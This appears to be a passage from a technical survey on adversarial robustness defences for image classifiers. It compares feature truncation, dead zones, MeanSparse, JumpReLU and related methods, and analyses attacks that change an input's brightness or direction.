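*Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021) describes the vote attack, which targets the votes directly. According to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022), the attack averages the votes and searches for a perturbation that maximises the classification loss of this average. Under ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, a capsule network kept 17.3% accuracy, while convolutional networks had 0%. When PGD attacked the votes, the capsule network's accuracy fell to 4.83%. Most of its apparent advantage therefore came from the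 difficulty of attacking through the routing procedure, and squash provided little protection of its own.

### Learning which features to weaken

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, describe A3, a method that rescales features without limiting their length. They usually insert it after the last block of a convolutional network, where it weakens some channels (the grids of values that each learned filter produces) more than others.

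A3 uses a small learned layer to select a group of channels. It adds up the absolute values in all channels, s₁, and in the selected ones, s₂, and computes

f = ln(1 + s₂)/ln(1 + s₁).

It then multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, f is about 0.67, so the selected channels shrink to about 33% of their original size and the others to about 67%. Unlike norm truncation, this changes the direction of the feature vector and therefore the balance of evidence between classes.

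The networks had A3 in place during adversarial training, which used ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. During training, a second version of the module amplified the same channels instead of weakening them. Additional loss terms were lower when the weakening version gave better predictions than the amplifying one. At test time, the networks used only the weakening version.

Gonçalves and colleagues tested A3 against the fast gradient sign method, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. They also switched the module off in a network trained with it, which separates the effect of the rescaling from the effect of the training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

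| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.04 | 47.51 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| Trained with A3, module off | 85.11 | 48.87 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37 | 57.01 | 52.33 | 47.28 |

Under PGD, A3 appears to add 9.5 percentage points, but most of this gain disappears when the module is off. Under AutoAttack, the stronger test, A3 adds only 3.0 points, and 2.4 of them remain with the module off, so rescaling at test time contributes about 0.6 points. The gap between the two attacks suggests that rescaling mainly makes PGD less effective and that most of the real improvement comes from the changed training.

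Gonçalves and colleagues chose smooth formulas partly to avoid gradient masking. They cite k-winners-take-all, an earlier defence that kept only the largest activations and was later found to mask gradients. But smoothness alone does not ensure that an attack works well, so the AutoAttack figures deserve more weight than those for PGD.

A3 improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 to 4.3 points across two networks, three datasets and three kinds of adversarial training. But applying it twice, after each of the last two blocks of ResNet-18, reduced that accuracy to 36.87%, well below that of the network without A3.

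A3 also lowered the average confidence of wrong predictions under 100-step PGD from 63.8% to 43.8%. The confidence of correct predictions fell about as much, from 80.7% to 60.9%. Lower confidence in errors is therefore weak evidence of robustness here, as it is for truncation in a bias-free network.

### How the four methods differ

| Method | What it shortens | Was the network trained with it? | Attacks |
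|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped hyperbolic classifiers | The whole feature vector, if longer than 1 | Yes | Fast gradient sign method, PGD |
| Feature norm clipping | Each vector in a grid, if much longer than the average | No, apart from updated batch normalisation statistics | White-box patches optimised through the defence |
| Capsule networks | Every capsule vector | Yes | Carlini–Wagner, boundary, DeepFool, universal, PGD, vote attack |
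| A3 | Every channel, by different factors | Yes, with adversarial training | Fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack |

Clipped hyperbolic classifiers have the formula most like input truncation, because they shorten one whole vector by one factor. Feature norm clipping is applied most like input truncation, because engineers can add it to a finished network. It also has the clearest benefit under attack, but it works by shortening some parts of the image's representation more than others, which truncating the whole input never does.

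## Does setting small values to zero work better?

Unlike norm truncation, a dead zone can change a vector's direction, so it can affect the decisions of a network without biases. Adding dead zones to leading adversarially trained networks has raised accuracy under attack by about one percentage point. Dead zones help more on MNIST, where most pixels are black, and hardly at all in ordinary residual networks on CIFAR-10. They also enlarge some perturbations.

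### What a dead zone removes and what it enlarges

With threshold t, a dead zone applies this rule to each coordinate:

D(xᵢ) = 0 if |xᵢ| ≤ t, and D(xᵢ) = xᵢ otherwise.

Its effect on a perturbation depends on the clean value.

- If the clean value is 0, a perturbation of 0.9t disappears, because the sum stays below the threshold.
- If the clean value is 0.95t, a perturbation of 0.1t lifts it to 1.05t. The output jumps from 0 to 1.05t, which is 10.5 times the perturbation.
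- If the clean value is 3t, a perturbation of 0.1t passes in full.

A dead zone, which sets values with magnitude below a threshold t to zero, has no Lipschitz constant. Any step across the threshold, however small, changes the output by about t, so the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit.

These jumps can outweigh the damping. Suppose a layer's values are spread evenly from well below −t to well above t, and an attacker moves each one by 0.1t. Among the coordinates that start or end inside the dead zone, about 90% lose their perturbation completely. The other 10% cross a threshold, and their outputs change by slightly more than t. Over all these coordinates, the squared length of the perturbation is about ten times what it would be without the dead zone.

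A dead zone works best when many values are close to zero and few are near the threshold, as in the black background of an MNIST digit. It doesn't help with a mid-grey photograph whose pixels are all 0.5, because a threshold of 0.1 leaves the image and any small perturbation of it unchanged.

Soft thresholding avoids the jump by also moving every larger value towards zero by t. It never enlarges a perturbation, but it distorts all the large values and does not reduce perturbations of them.

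### Keeping only the largest coefficients

Many images with few zero pixels are sparse when written as a sum of wavelets, which are small localised patterns, meaning that most of the wavelet coefficients are zero. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) based a defence on this in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*. Their front end computes an image's N wavelet coefficients, keeps the K largest in absolute value, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the image.

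The benefit is easier to see with pixels than with wavelets. Suppose a 10,000-pixel image has 200 bright pixels on a black background, and a linear classifier has weights of ±0.01. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.01 can change the score by 1. If the front end keeps only the 200 bright pixels, the same attack changes the score by 0.02. The change falls to K/N of its original size, or 2% here, where K is the number of pixels kept and N is the total number of pixels.

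For linear classifiers with random weights, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved that the front end reduces an attack's effect to about K/N of its original size if the attacker ignores the front end. If the attacker knows about it, that fraction is multiplied by at most a power of log N, provided each wavelet covers only a small part of the image.

Both results assume that the attack does not change which coefficients the front end keeps. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, a coefficient can change by at most εM, where M is the largest sum of absolute values of any wavelet's entries. For an image with exactly K nonzero coefficients, the smallest of them could shrink by εM while a zero coefficient grows to εM, so the kept set cannot change if the smallest nonzero coefficient exceeds 2εM in magnitude. With single pixels in place of wavelets, M is 1, so at ε = 0.2 this guarantee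 requires every nonzero pixel to be brighter than 0.4.

On MNIST, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues retrained a four-layer convolutional network behind a front end that kept 3.5% of each image's coefficients. Clean accuracy fell from 99.31% to 98.97%. Under PGD with ε = 0.2 and 100 random starting points, accuracy rose from 5.12% to 61.04%. They tried three ways of computing gradients through the front end and reported the accuracy under the most damaging one, which makes the result more credible. But MNIST suits the method unusually well, and they did not test harder images.

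### The forged function

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, put dead zones inside finished networks and called the operation a forged function. The rule for layer i is

f(x) = 0 if |x| ≤ cᵢ, and f(x) = x otherwise.

The threshold cᵢ is a fraction cʳ of the largest value that the layer produces on a sample of training images. All layers share the same fraction. With cʳ = 1/256, a layer whose largest value is 10 has a threshold of about 0.04. Finding the thresholds takes one pass through the images, usually a few minutes, and doesn't change the network's weights. Chen and colleagues note that a single outlier can distort the threshold, because the rule uses the maximum.

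In convolutional networks, the function came before the convolutions in each residual block, a group of layers with a skip connection around it. In transformers, the function was in the fully connected layers that follow attention.

Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns the layer that follows the dead zone and multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of A = WᵀW. If the dead zone sets some coordinates to zero, the matching columns of A no longer matter, and replacing them with zeros gives a new matrix A′. They then apply Gershgorin's circle theorem, which places every eigenvalue in a disc centred on a diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. Replacing columns with zeros moves some centres to zero and never enlarges a radius, so the theorem's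 upper limit on the eigenvalues cannot rise.

The conclusion that the largest eigenvalue fell is correct because deleting columns from W never increases its norm. A lower limit alone does not prove that the eigenvalue fell.

The argument wrongly treats the set of zeroed coordinates as fixed, when a perturbation can change it. For example, a layer that adds two inputs has W = (1, 1). With a threshold of 0.1 and the input (1, 0.095), the dead zone removes the second coordinate and the layer outputs 1. The largest eigenvalue falls from 2 to 1, and the layer's supposed Lipschitz constant falls from 1.41 to 1. If an attacker raises the second coordinate by 0.01, to 0.105, the output rises to 1.105, a change 10.5 times as large as the perturbation. Without the dead zone, the output would change by only 0.01.

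The argument holds if no value is close enough to the threshold for the attack to push it across. Chen and colleagues do not show that this is true of their networks.

They also define an "empirical Lipschitz constant", the largest value of ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ over a set of observed inputs. This measures how much the layer lengthens clean inputs, which can differ greatly from how much it lengthens perturbations. Suppose a layer multiplies its first coordinate by 1 and its second by 10, and the second coordinate of every clean input is zero. The empirical constant is 1, but the layer enlarges a perturbation of the second coordinate tenfold. The evidence for the forged function therefore has to come from the experiments.

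### What the forged function gained

Chen and colleagues started from three of the strongest networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. All three had already undergone adversarial training. The attacks had an l∞ limit of 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Clean, original | Clean, with dead zones | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, with dead zones |
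|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 93.20 | 70.69 | 71.70 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 74.97 | 42.67 | 44.00 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L transformer | 78.92 | 78.88 | 59.56 | 60.04 |

The gains range from 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, and clean accuracy falls by at most 0.25 points. Adversarial training accounts for nearly all the robustness in each case.

Chen and colleagues reported these as the best results on the leaderboard's three rankings, based on their own evaluation before they submitted the networks. That comparison dates from 2024, and the leaderboard may have changed since.

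Five other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks gained 0.9 to 2.7 points with cʳ = 1/128. Their clean accuracy also rose slightly, which the eigenvalue argument does not explain. At cʳ = 1/32, clean accuracy dropped so much that Chen and colleagues did not measure robustness.

### Did the attacks fail for the wrong reason?

A dead zone can mislead gradient-based attacks. At a value of 0.95t, its derivative is zero, so the gradient does not show that a small increase would make the output jump. Chen and colleagues therefore ran several checks for gradient masking.

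PGD did more damage than the single-step fast gradient sign method, and accuracy under PGD fell to zero as the perturbation limit grew. Perturbations computed on the original networks were less effective against the modified networks than attacking those networks directly with AutoAttack. Randomised smoothing, which certifies a network's average prediction under random noise, gave slightly larger certified radii for every network tested except one.

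AutoAttack also contains an attack that uses no gradients. The overall accuracy combines the results of all the attacks, so it cannot show whether this one succeeded where the others failed. Chen and colleagues still took the higher overall accuracy as evidence that it found no additional adversarial inputs.

Their results at higher thresholds do show masking. The table gives percentage accuracy for RST-AWP, a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially with extra images. The last column gives accuracy under perturbations computed on the original network.

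| Fraction cʳ | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dead zones | 88.25 | 60.04 | not given | 58.98 | 60.04 |
| 1/256 | 88.82 | 60.96 | 66.03 | 61.84 | 62.10 |
| 1/128 | 89.50 | 62.76 | 69.24 | 68.24 | 65.10 |
| 1/64 | 87.88 | 61.96 | 73.72 | 80.92 | 70.53 |

On the original network, the Carlini–Wagner attack was about as strong as AutoAttack. With cʳ = 1/64, accuracy was 80.92% under Carlini–Wagner but only 61.96% under AutoAttack. Even perturbations computed without knowledge of the dead zones lowered the modified network's accuracy more than the Carlini–Wagner attack did. The higher threshold had made the Carlini–Wagner attack fail, but many adversarial inputs remained.

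The CIFAR results on the leaderboard models used the lowest fraction, 1/256, where different attacks give much closer results. Some of the one-point gain may still come from masking. The most direct test for masking would be an attack that replaces the dead zone's gradient with a smooth approximation, but Chen and colleagues did not report one.

### Removing small deviations from the mean

Setting small values to zero does little to a feature whose usual value is far from zero. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) computes each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. It then sets any value within ασ of μ to μ instead of zero, and leaves all other values unchanged.

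With μ = 2, σ = 1 and α = 0.25, every value between 1.75 and 2.25 becomes 2. The output still jumps at the edges of this range. Raising a value from 2.24 to 2.26 raises the output from 2 to 2.26, which is 13 times the change in the input.

The reasoning is that the most common values of a feature carry the least information, so small variations around the mean should matter little for correct classification, though an attacker can still exploit them. The rule comes from adding a fixed penalty λ for every feature that differs from its mean. Setting a feature that differs by d back to its mean replaces that penalty with one of d²/2, which is smaller whenever d is below √(2λ).

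Amini and colleagues put the operation before every activation function of adversarially trained networks, without retraining them. On the leading CIFAR-10 network of the time, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 71.07% to 72.08%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.27% to 93.24%. The 1.01-point gain equals that of the forged function on CIFAR-10, although the base networks differ. On ImageNet, their modified network reached 59.64%, compared with 59.56% for the previous leader. The previous leader was not the network they modified, so that difference does not measure the method's benefit.

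They added the operation after training partly because its gradient is zero near the mean, where most values lie, which would prevent the network from learning. The zero gradient hinders gradient-based attacks in the same way, so these results also need to be tested with substitute gradients.

### JumpReLU

Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) had earlier tried a one-sided version in *JumpReLU*. They replaced each ReLU in a trained network with a function that outputs zero up to a threshold κ and leaves larger values unchanged. A higher κ is meant to increase robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

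The attacks had full access to the modified networks' gradients. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with ReLU first and JumpReLU second. The PGD column gives accuracy under a seven-step attack. The last two columns give the average size of the perturbations that fooled the network, as a percentage of the image's norm.

| Network | PGD accuracy | DeepFool perturbation | Trust-region perturbation |
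|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, ordinary training | 0.37 / 0.95 | 1.8 / 18.5 | 1.3 / 1.9 |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 60.43 / 67.89 | 7.5 / 43.8 | 4.8 / 6.1 |
| MobileNetV2, ordinary training | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.9 / 6.8 | 0.7 / 1.0 |
| MobileNetV2, adversarial training | 53.98 / 59.66 | 5.3 / 51.4 | 4.1 / 4.9 |

JumpReLU appears far more effective against DeepFool than against the trust-region attack, which Erichson and colleagues describe as the stronger of the two. For the adversarially trained MobileNetV2, JumpReLU makes the perturbation DeepFool needs almost ten times as large, but the one the trust-region attack needs only 1.2 times as large. As with capsule networks, DeepFool probably missed much smaller perturbations, so the trust-region figures are more reliable.

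JumpReLU hardly changed the PGD accuracy of the two ordinary networks. It raised the accuracy of the adversarially trained ones by six to seven points, but a seven-step attack may overstate this gain, because Erichson and colleagues found that PGD takes more steps to fool a network with JumpReLU.

### Keeping values away from the threshold

Even with small values set to zero, an attacker can make values near the threshold jump, and perturbations to large values still enter the network in full. Bakiskan, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs*, tried to prevent both by training the first layer to produce values in well-separated clusters, then rounding each value to its cluster.

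Each filter in this layer computes a weighted sum w·x and divides it by the sum of the absolute weights. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can therefore change the result by at most ε. If neighbouring clusters are more than 2ε apart and the rounding thresholds lie halfway between them, no allowed perturbation can move a value into another cluster, so the rounded output is the same with and without the attack. Rounding also removes perturbations of large values, which a dead zone would let through.

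With clusters at −1, 0 and 1, for example, the thresholds are ±0.5. If ε is 0.3, a value is safe when its size is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Bakiskan and colleagues call the range in between a danger zone, where an attacker can change the rounded output.

They trained the network in three stages. First, a penalty on values near zero spread the filters' outputs across the range from −1 to 1. Then a second penalty, on values near the thresholds, pushed the outputs into the three clusters. Finally, they added the rounding, froze the filters and trained the rest of the network on the rounded values.

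The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD with 20 random starts of 100 steps each. Because the rounding step has no usable gradient, the attacker could compute gradients as if that step left its input unchanged.

| Defence | MNIST, clean | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 0.1 |
| Polarising front end | 99.1 | 70.8 | 87.3 | 44.5 |
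| Adversarial training | 97.5 | 86.7 | 83.8 | 74.1 |

The front end helps a great deal without adversarial training, but is clearly less robust than it on both datasets. Bakiskan and colleagues explain that perfect separation is not possible in practice, so some values remain in the danger zones. The learned filters also resembled single pixels, so the front end did little more than round pixel values, which suits pictures that are nearly black and white. Finding filters that separate the values of more complex images, such as those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, remained an open problem.

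### Dropping the largest and smallest terms

*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* uses truncation against a different threat, an attacker who can change only k coordinates of the input, but by any amount. The defence multiplies each input coordinate by its weight, removes the k largest products and the k smallest (the most negative, rather than the closest to zero), and adds up the rest. With k = 1, the products 3, 2 and −2 leave only the 2.

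Suppose a linear classifier adds 100 products of 0.1 each, for a score of 10. An attacker who changes one of them to −1,000 lowers the score to −990.1 and flips the label. With k = 1, the defence drops the −1,000 and one of the unaltered terms. The remaining 98 terms add up to 9.8, the same total the defence would give without the attack. Norm truncation would not help, because the score would stay negative.

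The theory covers two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. An input is x = yμ + z, where μ is a fixed vector and z is Gaussian noise, independent in each coordinate. Without an attacker, the best classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The analysis sets the signal strength so that this classifier is wrong about 16% of the time.

Now let k*(e) be the largest number of changed coordinates at which the best possible classifier of any kind keeps its error at or below e. Let k_T(e) be the same number for the truncated sum with the best weights. With d coordinates in total, the analysis writes both numbers as powers of d, with exponents α*(e) and α_T(e). The main theorem states that

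α*(e) ≥ α_T(e) ≥ α*(e − c₁) − c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ shrink to zero as d grows. No classifier can therefore tolerate a substantially higher power of d than the truncated sum.

The proof of this limit uses an attack that randomises some coordinates so that they look the same for both classes. Any classifier then has to rely on the remaining coordinates.

The theorem compares exponents, so the truncated sum and the best classifier can still differ considerably at realistic dimensions. If c₂ were 0.1 for a 10,000-pixel image, for example, the truncated sum might tolerate only 40% as many changed pixels as the best classifier. The weights also have to suit the attack, so for neural networks the method combines truncation with adversarial training.

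The experiments in the 2022 version used fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional ones on CIFAR. The attack, Sparse-RS, searches at random for a few pixels to change and needs no gradients. All the networks were adversarially trained, and the truncated ones used k = 10. The table gives accuracy in per cent after up to 5,000 queries per image.

| Network | Clean | 3 pixels changed | 8 pixels changed |
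|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary first layer | 98.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.73 | 92.97 | 58.79 |
| CIFAR, ordinary | 87.68 | 39.65 | 26.36 |
| CIFAR, truncated | 87.27 | 67.77 | 53.13 |

Truncation helped considerably on both datasets, but attacks succeeded more often when the search ran longer. On MNIST with eight changed pixels, accuracy fell from 85.94% after 300 queries to 58.79% after 5,000.

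The method gives almost no protection against small changes to every pixel. For the linear classifier with 10,000 weights of ±0.01, moving each pixel by 0.01 shifts every product by 0.0001. Dropping 20 products reduces the total change in the score only from 1 to 0.998.

The 2024 version acknowledges that its tests did not include an adaptive attack. An attacker who knows the weights could keep the altered products just inside the range of the unaltered ones, so that the defence drops unaltered products instead. Each altered product can then shift the sum by only about the spread of the unaltered products, which limits the damage but does not prevent it.

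## How does an attacker defeat truncation by changing the input's norm?

Truncation only shrinks inputs whose norm exceeds r, so an attacker can avoid truncation by reducing the input's norm, which for an image means dimming it. A small perturbation of the dimmed image then reaches the network at full size. But dimming also shrinks the image, so most of the attacker's apparent gain comes from measuring the perturbation in absolute units rather than relative to the image. Whether dimming counts as an attack depends on the threat model.

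### Dimming an input until truncation stops

Suppose a classifier truncates its input at r = 1 and then chooses the positive class if the second coordinate exceeds 0.7. The input (3, 4) has length 5, so truncation rescales it to (0.6, 0.8), and the classifier chooses positive. To flip the decision, the attacker has to change the input's direction until its second coordinate is 0.7 times its length. The nearest such point is about (3.53, 3.46), so the smallest successful perturbation has Euclidean length 0.757.

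If the attacker first dims the input to a fifth of its brightness, it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Its length is then 1, so truncation does not change it, and lowering the second coordinate by 0.1 flips the decision. The classifier applies its threshold rule to the same vector whether the input is bright or dimmed, but dimming reduces the robust radius from 0.757 to 0.1.

Dimming alone can also flip the decision. At 17% of the original brightness, the input is (0.51, 0.68), and its second coordinate is below the threshold.

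| Brightness | Input | After truncation | Smallest perturbation that flips the label | As a share of the input's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.757 | 15% |
| 40% | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.303 | 15% |
| 20% | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.1 | 10% |
| 18% | (0.54, 0.72) | (0.54, 0.72) | 0.02 | 2% |
| 17% | (0.51, 0.68) | (0.51, 0.68) | Already flipped | – |

Dimming alone works here only because the fixed threshold of 0.7 acts like a bias.

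### How much of the protection is a matter of units

The smallest successful perturbation has length 0.757 for the bright input and 0.1 for the dimmed one, which is a 7.6-fold difference. A factor of 5 comes from the change in brightness. As a share of the input's length, the perturbation is 15% for the bright input and 10% for the dimmed one, so the relative protection differs only by a factor of 1.5.

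Truncation produces the factor of 1.5 by removing the radial part of a perturbation outside the ball. Inside the ball, both the radial and tangential parts count. The step (0, −0.1) that flips the dimmed input has a radial part of length 0.08 and a tangential part of length 0.06. Uniform scaling by 0.2 would also turn (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), but it would keep the radial part, so a perturbation of 0.5 would flip the label. Truncation raises the required perturbation to 0.757.

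The example overstates this benefit because it has only two dimensions, one of which is radial. In a 10,000-pixel image, removing the radial part shortens a typical perturbation by only about 0.005%.

Placing truncation in front of an existing classifier can reduce the robust radius. Without truncation, an attacker would have to lower the second coordinate of (3, 4) from 4 to 0.7, a change of 3.3. With truncation, a change of 0.757 is enough. The two systems are different classifiers because truncation makes the system compare the second coordinate with the input's length instead of a fixed number.

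*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) shows how strongly the choice of units can affect a robustness result. The paper trained separate networks on images with half, normal and double contrast. On one dataset, their clean accuracies were similar (97.97%, 98.34% and 98.44%). Networks trained on higher-contrast images were more robust to several attacks, with or without JPEG compression as a defence. Doubling an image's contrast halves the relative size of a fixed attack, which could explain much of the difference.

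### Attacks that only change the direction

Truncation preserves the input's direction, so an attacker can flip the label by rotating the input without reducing its norm. Turning (3, 4) by 8.7 degrees while keeping its length at 5 gives about (3.57, 3.50), which flips the label and moves the input by 0.759. A step at right angles to the input needs a length of 0.765. The smallest perturbation of any kind that flips the label has length 0.757, only about 1% less than the right-angle step, so being free to change the norm as well helps the attacker very little.

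In *Angular Gradient Sign Method*, Jo, Yang and Kim (2025) compared radial and tangential changes in the internal features of hyperbolic networks. They attacked each image with the fast gradient sign method, split the resulting movement of its feature vector into a radial and an angular (tangential) part, and applied each part separately. On CIFAR-100, the radial part left accuracy at its clean value of 53.44%, while the angular part reduced it to 25.56%.

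The comparison shows that changes in direction accounted for most of the attack's effect. It does not show how much harm each part does per unit of movement, because the two parts may have differed in length. Jo and colleagues then designed an angular attack, which aims only to change the direction of the features. It reduced accuracy to 13.93%, compared with 19.67% for the ordinary fast gradient sign method at the same limit of 8/255. The advantage was smaller for attacks with many steps, where accuracy was 7.86% with the angular version and 9.24% with ordinary PGD.

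These are changes to internal features, and changing an image's direction can change the length of its feature vector as well as the direction. Still, the result fits the geometry of the example. If a decision depends mainly on direction, the attacker's best option is to change the direction, and a defence that removes only changes in length doesn't prevent that.

An attack can also shorten the input and change its direction at the same time. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an early attack on MNIST that only lowers pixel values, choosing the pixels whose reduction most favours a wrong class. The attack produced successful examples for every pair of original and target digits, and its changes seemed harder to see than those made by raising pixel values. Lowering pixel values always shortens an image, which weakens truncation. The benefit is small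 in the two-number example, where the attacker can either lower the second coordinate of (3, 4) by 1.06 or raise the first by 1.08.

### Raising the norm instead

For the power map, the attacker would brighten the input instead of dimming it. With k = 2, the map multiplies a small tangential perturbation by the input's norm, so raising the norm from 0.1 to 2 makes the perturbation in the output 20 times as large.

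For example, the tangential perturbation (0.008, −0.006) has length 0.01. It moves the map's output by about 0.001 when added to (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1, and by about 0.02 when added to (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2.

The perturbation is 10% of the first input's length but only 0.5% of the second's. The map preserves these proportions, so in a bias-free network the brighter input is harder to attack with the same perturbation. But brightening the input helps the attacker if a later step has a fixed scale. If the classifier again chooses positive when the second output coordinate exceeds 0.7, the input (0.06, 0.08) is classified as negative because the map sends it to (0.006, 0.008). Brightening it to a length of 0.94 raises the second output coordinate to 0.707 and flips the label.

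A defender can keep every input inside the unit ball by first dividing each image by the norm of an all-white image, but raising an input's norm from 0.1 to 1 still lets through ten times as much.

### The case for excluding dimming

The defender can reply that dimming lies outside the threat model. Moving (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8) is a perturbation of length 4, and the final step of 0.1 leaves the input 4.08 from its starting point. The direct attack requires a perturbation of only 0.757. If the perturbation budget is 0.5, no attack flips the decision, with or without dimming.

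Common budgets for image classifiers also rule out strong dimming. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the usual l∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR images, which lets an attacker dim a mid-grey image by only about 6%. Zhao defends such budgets because they define precisely what the attacker may do, even though no norm models human perception perfectly.

The defender can also argue that a very small r forces the attacker to dim the image heavily. To escape truncation, the attacker has to dim an image of norm ρ to the fraction r/ρ of its brightness. Truncation reduces tangential perturbations by the same fraction, so stronger damping requires more dimming.

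With r = 1, the attacker has to dim the mid-grey image of length 50 to 2% of its brightness. Pixels at 0.5 and 0.6 would then both round to step 3 of 255. This rounding would erase much of the picture and leave no room for a fine adversarial pattern. With r = 25, dimming to half brightness is enough, but truncation would only have halved the perturbation in the undimmed image.

### The case for allowing it

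People usually recognise a photograph at half brightness, and an attacker may have no reason to stay within a norm ball. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised defence research in general for assuming this limit. They found that well over fifty recent papers used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random clean input and may add a perturbation of limited norm. They looked for a real system where an attacker's altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

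One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to avoid an automatic copyright filter. The viewers cooperate with the attacker, so they accept cropping, a large border or a recording of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. They would presumably accept a moderately darker picture too. In other cases, the attacker has no original image to preserve. For example, someone trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show the camera anything.

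Gilmer and colleagues also argued that norms are a poor substitute for human perception. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but for most images it is a large perturbation under the usual norms. Dimming likewise changes every pixel while preserving what the picture shows.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* gives a different reason for using norm balls, which does not depend on whether people notice the change. Researchers need correct labels for attacked images, and asking people to label each one is slow and expensive. They therefore choose a ball small enough that every image inside it should have the same class as the clean image at its centre. Ideally, the ball is as large as possible without including images of other classes. By this reasoning, a test should include a dimmed image whenever its correct label is still clear.

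A threat model has to allow dimming separately from other changes, because a ball large enough to include dimming could also allow an attacker to turn a 4 into a real 9, and the classifier would then be right to change its answer. A digit drawn with 100 white pixels has a Euclidean norm of 10, so halving its brightness moves it by 5. Leaving out the digit 1, the closest pair of MNIST digits from different classes that the overview found was a 4 and a 9 at a Euclidean distance of 2.83.

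This criticism applies to every defence that assumes a norm ball, but it is especially relevant to truncation because the amount of damping depends on the input's length. An attacker who can choose the exposure also controls the damping. *CARBEN* (2022), a benchmark for combined attacks, mentions that adjusting a camera's aperture could produce a brightness attack, but an attacker who can only put a sticker on an object cannot adjust the camera.

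### What brightness and contrast attacks achieve

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) tested brightness and contrast changes as attacks in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*. The contrast attack multiplies every pixel by the same factor, and the brightness attack adds the same constant to every pixel. Both then clip pixel values to between 0 and 1. The attacker uses up to ten gradient steps to find the most harmful factor or constant within a set range. The full attack combines these changes with others and also searches for the most damaging order in which to apply them.

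The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet as the attacker gains options. Each column adds one option to those in the columns before it. The last network was adversarially trained on the combined attacks.

| Training | Clean | Hue, saturation and rotation | Plus brightness | Plus contrast | Plus l∞ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
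| Fast l∞ adversarial training | 53.8 | 12.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Training on combined attacks | 60.0 | 44.5 | 42.2 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

Adding brightness and contrast changes to the attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by a further 12.3 percentage points. This result does not isolate the effect of either change, because the attacker had already altered the colours and rotated the image.

Training against l∞ perturbations did not protect the networks from the other changes. With all five changes and no l∞ perturbation, the network with fast adversarial training had 3.6% accuracy, compared with 21.1% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, Hsiung and colleagues compared two attacks on a WideResNet trained with another form of l∞ adversarial training. Its accuracy was 30.0% when the attack combined hue, saturation and an l∞ perturbation, and 10.1% when brightness and contrast replaced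 hue and saturation.

The combined attacks also changed the ranking of the ten leading CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. The new order had a rank correlation of at most 0.38 with the order under AutoAttack, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

None of these networks used truncation, which would block part of the contrast attack. If an image's norm exceeds r both before and after its pixels are multiplied by a factor, truncation cancels the factor exactly. This fails when brightening pushes pixels past white. For example, multiplying pixels of 0.5 and 0.8 by 1.5 gives 0.75 and 1.2, and clipping the second to 1 changes the ratio between them.

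Truncation does not cancel the brightness attack, because adding a constant changes the image's direction. Suppose half the pixels of a 100-by-100 image are 0.1 and the other half are 0.5. Adding 0.3 to all of them gives 0.4 and 0.8, which raises the image's norm from 36 to 63. With r = 1, the added brightness reduces the difference between dark and bright pixels that reaches the network from 0.0111 to 0.0063. Without truncation, that difference would stay at 0.4.

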